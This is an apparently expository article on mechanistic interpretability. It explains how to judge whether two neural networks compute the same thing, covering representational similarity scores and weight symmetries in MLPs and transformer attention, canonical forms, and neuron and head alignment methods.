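# Invariance and equivalence of internal computations in mechanistic interpretability

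## What it means for two networks to compute the same thing

Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers a neural network computes between input and output to explain how it arrives at that output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and looks only at input-output pairs from a finite test set.

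Training constrains a network's outputs much more than the steps that produce them. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights (different "random seeds") can therefore end up with very different weights and still give nearly the same answers. Whether they compute the same thing depends on what "the same" means. Researchers use at least five definitions, and evidence that two networks match under one is often weak evidence that they match under another.

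### Inside a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and each entry in that list is a neuron. A plain stack of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

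Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this stream twice. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing $h$ for the stream as it enters the layer,

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

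The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For every position, each head computes how much weight to give to the other positions it can read, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream, which moves information from one position to another. The MLP block then works on each position separately. Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token's numbers plus everything that earlier heads and MLP blocks added. Barez and colleagues explain that this is why researchers can split a transformer's computation into contributions from single components.

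A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on a task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the word in *Zoom In* for small groups of linked features in image-recognition networks. A feature there is a neuron or a combination of neurons that responds to something like a curve or a dog's head. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) score a circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone and the whole network disagree.

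To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes a component or a direction, or replaces its activation by a fixed or resampled value, and the experimenter then looks at what the output loses. Activation patching replaces an activation by the one that the same network computed on another input. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer is "John". If copying one head's activation from the second run into the first switches the prediction to "John", that head carries information about who should receive the drink. (Patching that tests a network against a written-out algorithm goes by the name of interchange intervention.)

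*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a subspace, meaning a set of directions among a network's activations. A subspace is sufficient if the network still performs the task when the experimenter keeps only that subspace, and necessary if removing it brings performance close to chance. A subspace can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance when the network holds a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

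### Five relations between networks

1. Same weights up to symmetry. A weight symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, is the simplest case. Two networks stand in this relation if a change from an agreed list of symmetries turns the weights of one into the weights of the other.
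2. Functional equivalence: the two networks give the same output for every possible input.
3. Behavioural match: they give the same or nearly the same outputs on a chosen set of inputs, with nothing claimed about other inputs.
4. Same representations up to a linear map. For some layer in each network, one matrix converts the activations of the first into those of the second, on all the inputs tested.
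5. Same algorithm. Both networks go through the same intermediate steps at a stated level of detail. The simpler algorithm is then an interpretation, and each network that carries it out is an implementation of it.

Each of the first three relations implies the next, but not the reverse. Two networks of different widths can be functionally equivalent even though no reordering of neurons makes their weights coincide. Two networks can also match in behaviour on the test set but differ outside it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that high agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that differences tend to widen on inputs unlike the training data. Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so experiments on outputs alone can establish only the third relation, and functional equivalence has to be proved from the weights.

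Representational similarity does not fit on this ladder. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that seemingly similar representations can still lead to different outputs. We can safely infer only that networks with clearly different outputs have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for all of the difference in outputs.

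Most interpretability research aims to find the fifth relation, but functional equivalence does not imply it. For example, XOR ("exclusive or") returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. One procedure computes it as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), and another as (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x).

| x | y | x OR y | x AND y | x AND NOT y | y AND NOT x | XOR, by either procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
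| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give the same outputs on all four rows, but their intermediate values carry different information. Under the first procedure, the two middle rows have the same intermediate values (1 and 0), so those values don't show which input was 1. The second procedure's intermediate values do distinguish those rows, but they are 0 and 0 whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1, two cases that the first procedure separates. No rule, linear or otherwise, could therefore convert either procedure's intermediate values into the other's.

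An intervention distinguishes the two procedures even though their outputs match. If we run each one on x = 1, y = 1 but replace its first intermediate value with the one from x = 1, y = 0, only the second procedure's output changes. The first procedure's intermediate value is 1 for both inputs, so its output stays 0. In the second, the replacement changes the intermediate value from 0 to 1, which also changes the output from 0 to 1.

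It is harder to tell which algorithm a trained network computes, because its intermediate steps are unlabeled. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and found that more than one algorithm passed the field's standard tests as an explanation of that network. In a term they borrow from statistics, the explanation was not identifiable. An explanation is identifiable if, up to a stated equivalence, it is the only one that fits the evidence and criteria in use.

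### Equivalence classes, invariants and canonical forms

The terms for things that are written differently but are the same in substance come from mathematics, and fractions illustrate them. The fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are different pairs of whole numbers with the same value. Two fractions a/b and c/d are equivalent when ad = bc, and all the fractions equivalent to 1/2 form an equivalence class.

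An invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every member of a class. The decimal value is an invariant of this class because it is always 0.5, but the numerator is not because it varies. Sign is also an invariant, but a weak one. Two fractions with different signs cannot be equivalent, but two with the same sign may not be equivalent either, since 1/2 and 1/3 are both positive.

A canonical form is a representative chosen from each equivalence class by a fixed rule. For fractions, the usual rule is lowest terms with a positive denominator, so the canonical form of 2/4 is 1/2. Two fractions are equivalent exactly when their canonical forms are identical, so we can test equivalence by putting both in canonical form and comparing the symbols.

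The same terms apply to networks. A hidden layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and the weight settings that differ only by ordering form one equivalence class. The sum of all the squared weights is an invariant of that class, as is the output on any given input, but the weights of "the first neuron" are not. Sorting the neurons by a number each one has, such as its bias (the constant it adds to its weighted sum), gives a canonical form, provided no two neurons tie.

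Approximate agreement is not transitive, so it does not sort networks into classes. If network A agrees with B on 99 of 100 test inputs, and B agrees with C on 99, A and C may agree on only 98. A long enough chain of near matches can connect two networks that agree on few inputs.

### Measuring whether representations are similar

Researchers measure the fourth relation with a range of numerical scores. They nearly always run $n$ inputs through both networks, record one layer's activations from each as tables $X$ and $Y$ with a row per input and a column per neuron, and subtract the mean of each column. The scores differ in which transformations of the tables leave them unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues call two representations equivalent with respect to a group of transformations if some member of the group turns one into the other, and they call a measure invariant to that group if applying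 any of those transformations to either table never changes its score.

Linear regression predicts the columns of $X$ from those of $Y$ and reports the share of variance that the best prediction explains,

$$R^2 = 1 - \min_B \frac{\lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is lopsided. Any invertible mixing of the neurons in $Y$ leaves it alone, because $B$ can undo the mixing, but stretching one direction of $X$ makes that direction count for more.

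Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain, and averages the correlations. This average stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of $X$, $Y$, or both.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not match neurons at all. For each network it tabulates the inner product between every pair of inputs, which records which inputs the network treats as alike, and then compares the two tables. In its linear form, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give it,

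$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables.

| Measure | Ignores rotations and reflections | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores any invertible linear map |
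|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | yes | yes | only in the network used as predictor |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |

One argument for ignoring every invertible map is that if a matrix $A$ transforms a layer's activations, multiplying the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ keeps the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues reject this as a basis for measurement. First, they prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a score that ignores invertible maps gives the same value for every full-rank representation, because an invertible matrix can turn any full-rank table of activations into any other. Second, they found that networks trained from different random seeds develop similar directions of greatest variance, so how much activations vary along each direction carries information that CCA discards.

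Two other measures are common. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation that brings one table closest to the other and measures the remaining distance. For each input, mutual nearest neighbours lists the $k$ closest inputs in each network and measures how much the two lists overlap.

All of these scores need a baseline, because unrelated representations do not score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows roughly as the layer's width divided by the number of inputs, so wide networks look alike simply because they are wide. For $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ inputs, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Many studies also report the best score over all pairs of layers, which inflates the result for deep networks because they have more pairs. The paper proposes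 shuffling the rows of one table many times, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled tables produce. Most older comparisons of networks of different sizes lack this step, so their raw scores deserve caution.

### Four tasks that recur

Much of the evidence on shared computation comes from a few tasks with clear right answers. XOR is the smallest of these tasks. Networks that compute it can be small enough for a researcher to list and check every circuit in them.

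Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Schiffman uses 53 as the divisor, so 50 + 10 gives 7. Small transformers trained on this task show grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly. Researchers can look for a new mechanism forming at the time of this jump.

Subject-verb agreement is a task for full-size language models. After "The key next to the cabinets", the model should prefer "is" to "are", although the nearest noun is plural. The experimenter compares the model's scores for singular and plural verbs.

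The sentence about Mary and John above is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). To answer "Mary", a model has to keep track of two names, detect which one occurs twice and output the other. Earlier work traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 as the third of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. They said that better evidence would require characterising several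 features, then showing that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them. Finding correlated neurons would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies correlate strongly but are different features.

Six years later, Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. Weak universality is the claim that networks converge on the same algorithms, possibly in different internal codes, and they cite recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as evidence for it. They find less support for strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. The evidence for this version comes mostly from similarity scores of the kind described above, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

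What counts as the same computation determines how far an explanation of one network applies to others. Olah and colleagues compared a lack of universality across networks to a biology in which every species had cells with entirely different parts. Researchers would then have to pick a few models especially important to society and hope that they stopped changing every year. Schiffman warns that someone who studies one trained network may be describing accidents of one training run. Without some form of universality, a developer who finds the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour has no reason to expect the same mechanism after retraining the model from a new seed.

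## Weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and canonical forms

Anyone who compares networks by their weights has to account for the weight symmetries first. Each symmetry has its own invariants and usually a standard canonical form, although the rule defining that form often allows a few different weight settings.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take an MLP with one hidden layer,

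$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

where $x$ is a row vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. A permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in every row and column, reorders the hidden neurons if we replace $W_1$ by $W_1P$, $b_1$ by $b_1P$ and $W_2$ by $P^{\top}W_2$. Since $\sigma$ treats all neurons alike, $\sigma(zP) = \sigma(z)P$. The next layer then multiplies by $PP^{\top}$, which is the identity, so the output stays the same.

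Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer preserves the unordered collection of neurons, each with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Sorting the neurons by bias gives a canonical form, but it is sensitive to small changes. If two neurons have biases of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny difference between training runs can reverse their order and swap the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices. Sums over neurons, such as the symmetrised weight tensors of polynomial networks, avoid this problem because they don't depend on order.

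ReLU adds a second freedom. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so a neuron's incoming weights and bias can grow by a factor $c$ while its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. For example,

$$3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1) = 6\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5).$$

Both sides are 9 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = -1$. The point where the neuron switches on ($x = -0.5$) and the slope beyond it (6) are invariants. The sum of squared weights and biases is 14 on the left and 37.25 on the right, so it is not an invariant, although reordering neurons never changes it. Whether a quantity is an invariant therefore depends on which symmetries are included.

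The usual canonical form rescales each neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. An alternative makes the incoming and outgoing weight vectors the same length. Of all the rescaled versions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, so training with weight decay (a penalty on that sum) pushes networks towards it. Neither rule works for a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero.

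The weight changes that leave the function unchanged depend on the nonlinearity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known cases and gives a general rule that if transforming the input of $\sigma$ has the same effect as an invertible linear transformation of its output, the next layer's weights can undo it. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can both flip sign. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, permits neither sign flips nor rescaling of single neurons. The gated MLPs in many current language models do allow rescaling, because they multiply each neuron's activation by a second, linear term, whose weights can be multiplied by a nonzero constant if the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by it. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the two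 layers, because only the product $W_1W_2$ matters.

A harder problem is whether symmetries account for every case in which two sets of weights compute the same function. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand et al., 2026) traces this problem to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Fefferman and Markel solved it for tanh MLPs in 1993 by showing that, apart from exceptional weights, the function determines the architecture and the weights up to permutations and sign flips.

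### Changes of basis inside an attention head

An attention head uses four matrices. Let $X$ hold the stream of a text, one row per token, with $d$ numbers in each row. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ convert each row into two shorter vectors of $d_h$ numbers, and the inner product of one token's query with another token's key scores how strongly the first attends to the second. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts what the head will move, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it back into the stream. Adding up $h$ heads gives

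$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_Q^{(i)}W_K^{(i)\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)X\,W_V^{(i)}W_O^{(i)},$$

where softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The query and key matrices appear only as the product $A = W_QW_K^{\top}$, and the value and output matrices only as $B = W_VW_O$. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrices $M$ and $N$, we can therefore replace

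$$W_Q \to W_QM^{\top},\quad W_K \to W_KM^{-1},\quad W_V \to W_VN,\quad W_O \to N^{-1}W_O.$$

The first product becomes $W_QM^{\top}(M^{-1})^{\top}W_K^{\top} = W_QW_K^{\top}$, and $N$ cancels in the second. The function therefore fixes the meaning of $A$ and $B$, but not of the individual numbers in a query, key or value vector.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones for typical weights. Their theorem compares two attention modules with the same number of heads and assumes that

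- the query-key and value dimensions are no larger than $d$;
- every product $A$ and $B$ has the highest rank its factors allow;
- no two heads of the first module have the same $A$;
- no two heads of the second module have the same $A$.

The two modules then give the same output for every input of every length if and only if we can turn one module's weights into the other's by reordering the heads and transforming each head with its own invertible $M$ and $N$.

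In the proof, subtracting one module from the other gives a larger module whose output is always zero. By a lemma, if heads with different query-key products sum to zero for every input, all their value-output products are zero. The rank assumption rules out zero value-output products, so each head of the first module must have a partner in the second with the same $A$ and $B$. Two full-rank factorisations of the same matrix differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives $M$ and $N$.

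The assumptions on distinct heads are necessary. If two heads have the same $A$, they have the same attention pattern, and only the sum of their value-output products $B$ affects the output. Moving any part of one head's $B$ to the other then leaves the function unchanged. Randomly initialised weights satisfy all the assumptions almost surely, but training can bring heads close to violating them.

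GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with $d_h = 64$. The matrices $M$ and $N$ have $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free entries each, so the weights of the 144 heads can change in $2 \times 144 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$ independent directions without affecting the output. This number is equal to about 1% of the model's parameter count.

GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector to every key, which shifts all the attention scores in a row by the same amount. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the key biases are redundant. A value bias does affect the output, but because the attention weights add up to 1, it contributes the same constant at every position and can be moved into the output bias.

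### Rotary position encoding

The formula above does not include word order. Older models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each token before the first layer. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that fixed position vectors of this kind do not change the symmetry of attention, because they shift only the input.

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It splits the $d_h$ coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

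$$x_m\,W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top},$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is the rotation for the distance between them. The matrix $M^{\top}$ now has to get past $R_{m-n}$ before it can cancel, so it must commute with the rotation for every distance.

RoPE restricts the query-key symmetry to matrices that commute with its rotations. Each pair of coordinates can be treated as one complex number, and RoPE multiplies the $j$-th number by $e^{i(m-n)\varphi_j}$ for tokens at positions $m$ and $n$. A matrix that commutes with all these multiplications cannot mix pairs that rotate at different speeds, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale. If all the speeds differ, this leaves two free numbers per pair, or $d_h$ per head instead of $d_h^2$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that there are more free numbers if several pairs rotate at the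 same speed, since those pairs can mix. The invariant under RoPE is the family of products $W_QR_{\tau}W_K^{\top}$, one for each distance $\tau$. RoPE does not affect the value-output symmetry.

In many models, several query heads also share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. All the heads in a group must then use the same change of basis. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points this out for queries and keys, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) does so for values. The table gives the number of free dimensions for a layer with 32 query heads of dimension 128, split into 8 groups when the layer uses grouped-query attention.

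| Attention layer | Query-key freedom | Value-output freedom |
|---|---|---|
| No RoPE, no grouping | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| RoPE | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| RoPE and grouping | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Even the small remaining freedom makes some common measurements meaningless as descriptions of the function. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) in a RoPE head have a cosine similarity of 0. If we triple the first pair of coordinates in every key and divide it by three in every query, all the attention scores stay the same, but the two keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

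Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a 2025 method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two models with the same function can make it discard different tokens. They propose an alternative that weights the difference between two keys by the queries that actually occur,

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[qq^{\top}]\,(k_1-k_2),$$

with queries and keys written as columns. This is the average squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other, so no change of basis affects it. They also consider an objection: training produces one particular set of weights, and its geometry is a fact about that model. They accept this, but a researcher who wants to claim more than that about the geometry then has to show that it is stable across seeds and training runs.

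### Rotating the residual stream

Attention heads and MLP blocks take a normalized version of the residual stream as input. In GPT-2, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual vector's $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

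The gains stand in the way of rotation because they single out coordinates, but they can be folded into the next layer. Write $n(h)$ for the normalised stream, $\gamma$ for the gains and $\beta$ for the shifts. Then

$$\big(n(h)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)+\beta\big)W + b = n(h)\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W\big) + (\beta W + b).$$

Folding LayerNorm's gains $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ into the next linear layer changes that layer's weights to $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ and its bias to $\beta W + b$, and sets the gains to 1 and the shifts to 0. Mean subtraction is linear, so we can also apply it to every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream. The stream then has mean zero at all depths, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

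What remains divides each token's vector by its length, apart from a constant factor, and a rotation $U$ doesn't change length. Hence $n(hU) = n(h)U$. If every matrix and bias that writes to the stream gets an extra $U$ on the right, and every matrix that reads from it gets $U^{\top}$ on the left, each reader computes

$$n(hU)\,U^{\top}W = n(h)\,UU^{\top}W = n(h)\,W,$$

exactly as before. The inner products between token vectors survive, and with them all lengths and angles, as do the singular values of $A$ and $B$. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions.)

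The rotation must be the same at every depth, because each skip connection adds a layer's output to the existing residual stream, and both must use the same coordinates. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counts the rotation's free dimensions for a model that keeps LayerNorm's mean subtraction. In such a model, the rotation must leave the all-ones vector unchanged, so it has $\tfrac12(d-1)(d-2)$ free dimensions, or 293,761 for GPT-2 Small. Including the free dimensions from the attention heads, his total is 1,473,409, or 1.3% of the parameters.

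He gives 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but this is too high because LLaMA uses RoPE. Accounting for RoPE across the model's 5,120 heads of dimension 128 reduces the query-key share from 83.9 million to about 0.66 million, and the total to about 118 million.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, caution that a full block with LayerNorm, biases and element-wise nonlinearities does not allow arbitrary changes of basis in the residual stream. This is true while LayerNorm's gains are in place. Even without the gains, it remains true of changes that stretch the space, because these alter lengths. For rotations, however, the biases and nonlinearities are not obstacles if all the weights change together. The biases rotate with the matrices that write to the stream, and the nonlinearity acts on the MLP's hidden neurons,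 whose values stay the same.

### Canonical forms in use

Folding the normalisation gives the simplest canonical form, and the result is unique for any network. It should come before any comparison of products, because it changes $A$ into $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)A\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and so changes its singular values. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score the next token, so folding the last gains into only one of these copies makes them differ.

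For an attention head, one can simply keep $A$ and $B$ and discard the factors. The products are unique, but they are large. In GPT-2 Small, $A$ has 589,824 entries against 98,304 in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together. Singular value decomposition gives a compact alternative. It writes $A = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is diagonal and holds the singular values in descending order, and then splits them evenly:

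$$W_Q = U\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad W_K = V\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, use this balanced factorisation to analyse the query-key part of a head.

The singular value decomposition of $A$ is not unique, because each pair of matching columns in $U$ and $V$ can flip sign together. A further rule has to fix the signs. If two singular values are equal, the two corresponding pairs of columns can also rotate together by any angle, and no rule based on $A$'s singular values can determine the angle.

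Near ties are almost as bad in practice. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.001 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.001\\ 0.001 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

differ by at most 0.001 in any entry, but the singular vectors of the first lie along the axes and those of the second along the diagonals. Two heads that do nearly the same thing can therefore look quite different in canonical form. It is safer to compare the subspace that the nearly tied columns span, which barely changes.

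With RoPE, this factorisation cannot be used for queries and keys, because the change of basis usually does not commute with the rotations. A canonical form has to work within each pair of coordinates. For example, one can scale the pair's query and key weights to the same overall size, then rotate both until one chosen entry is zero and its neighbour is positive.

The natural axes for the residual stream are its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The compression method SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates the stream onto these axes. If $H$ holds the stream activations for a fixed set of inputs, the new axes are the eigenvectors $V$ of $H^{\top}H$, and the rotated stream is $HV$. For an equivalent network whose stream is $HU$, the eigenvectors are $U^{\top}V$, so the rotated stream is $HUU^{\top}V = HV$, the same as for the first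 network.

This canonical form does not fix the signs of the components or the rotation among components with equal variance. It also depends on which inputs the researcher runs, so a comparison needs the same inputs for both networks. SliceGPT computes a new rotation for each block. A standard transformer does not allow this, so SliceGPT inserts a matrix into each skip connection to convert between coordinates. These changes leave the function unchanged. SliceGPT then compresses the network by deleting the components with the least variance, which preserves the function only approximately.

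François and Ravera propose rewriting attention in terms of what they call relational invariants, to avoid choosing a representative. The model would work with $XX^{\top}$, the table of inner products between tokens, or with learned versions $XAX^{\top}$, instead of the token vectors $X$. Training would update the products of the attention matrices instead of their factors. The table $XX^{\top}$ determines $X$ up to a rotation or reflection, so it keeps everything that those symmetries preserve. For queries and keys, however, they consider only rotations that act on both alike, which form a smaller group than the one in the theorem above. The proposal is conceptual so far, and they present no benchmarked implementation and claim no gain in speed or accuracy.

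### Matching neurons and heads between two models

Canonical forms work well for networks that are exactly equivalent. Separately trained networks are at best approximately equivalent, so researchers usually align one to the other instead of standardising each on its own. The best-known method for neurons is Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2023. It searches for the reordering of one network's hidden neurons that brings it closest to the other, judged either by their activations or by the weights alone. For a single layer this is an assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs at the lowest total cost, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. But reordering one layer changes how well the neurons in the next layer match, so for a deep network the method improves one layer at a time and may miss the best overall match.

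The usual test of a match is linear mode connectivity, which measures the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is how far this loss rises above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. Without alignment, the barrier is often high even between two copies of one network whose neurons are in a different order, because the midpoint averages unrelated neurons.

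*Functional Equivalence in Attention* extends the method to attention. It first pairs heads by comparing their products $A$ and $B$, which do not change with the basis, and then looks for the matrices $M$ and $N$ that align the factors within each pair. In tests on small transformers with four heads, the researchers retrained only the first attention layer. The method's chosen pairing ranked between about second and fifth on average among the 24 possible pairings. Barriers stayed high without the second step. Restricting that step to rotations lowered the barrier to 10–16% of its unaligned height, and searching over all changes of basis lowered it to 7–12%.

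The results were much weaker when Tran and colleagues retrained the whole model. Low barriers appeared only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, no reordering of heads or choice of seed that they tried produced a low barrier. The models may really differ by more than a symmetry, or the search may have missed the right alignment. They cannot rule out a missed alignment, because nobody has a way to certify that a match is optimal, and the theorem on attention covers only a single module. To their knowledge, nobody has characterised all the symmetries of a deep transformer.

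### Privileged bases

A space has a privileged basis if the architecture singles out certain axes, and the standard example is the hidden layer of an MLP. Suppose two hidden neurons have inputs (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, the inputs become about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, no linear change in the next layer's weights can compensate for a general rotation of the inputs. *GaugeQuant*, which uses the symmetries of transformers to find coordinates that tolerate rounding to a few bits, has the same limit. The weights can compensate for any rotation of the value vectors, but they cannot fully compensate for a rotation of the MLP's hidden neurons.

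It therefore makes sense to ask what one MLP neuron responds to. The function a network computes does not determine what coordinate 17 of its residual stream responds to, because another network with the same function can spread that coordinate over all the others. A privileged basis makes it possible for its axes to be meaningful, since a feature that lies along an axis then differs from one that does not, but it does not guarantee that they are. A direction in the residual stream can still be meaningful, but a researcher has to find it through what writes to it and what reads from it.

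Training can privilege a basis even where the architecture does not. Under plain gradient descent, two networks that start as rotated copies of each other remain so, because rotating a network also rotates its gradient. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and this per-coordinate scaling does not commute with rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic reported in 2023 that single coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained transformers. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam. Such a pattern is a real property of the trained weights, although the function does not depend on which coordinates show it.

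### Equivalent weights that the symmetries miss

The symmetries so far are linear or permute components, and they apply to all weights of a given architecture. (Nonlinear changes of coordinates become important when we compare algorithms.) Particular settings of the weights can allow additional changes that leave the function the same.

*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* gives the example of the function $f(x) = abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$. Multiplying $a$ by a nonzero $c$ and dividing $b$ by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, and any two weight settings with the same nonzero product are related in this way. Settings whose product is zero may not be. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but no $c$ turns one into the other. The paper therefore calls a symmetry group maximal if it accounts for all equivalent weights outside an exceptional set, which must be the solution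 set of some polynomial equations. This set has zero volume, so random weights almost never fall in it, but trained weights can lie in or near it.

Neurons provide several examples. If a ReLU neuron's input is never positive, the neuron is dead and its outgoing weights can take any value. If its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights are free instead. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias are duplicates, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so that 3 and 4 do the same as 7 and 0. ReLU networks can also be equivalent without any dead or duplicate neuron. For all $x$ and $y$,

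$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y),$$

because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$ and the three inputs on the left add up to zero. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one side into the other. The result for tanh networks therefore does not carry over to ReLU in the same simple form.

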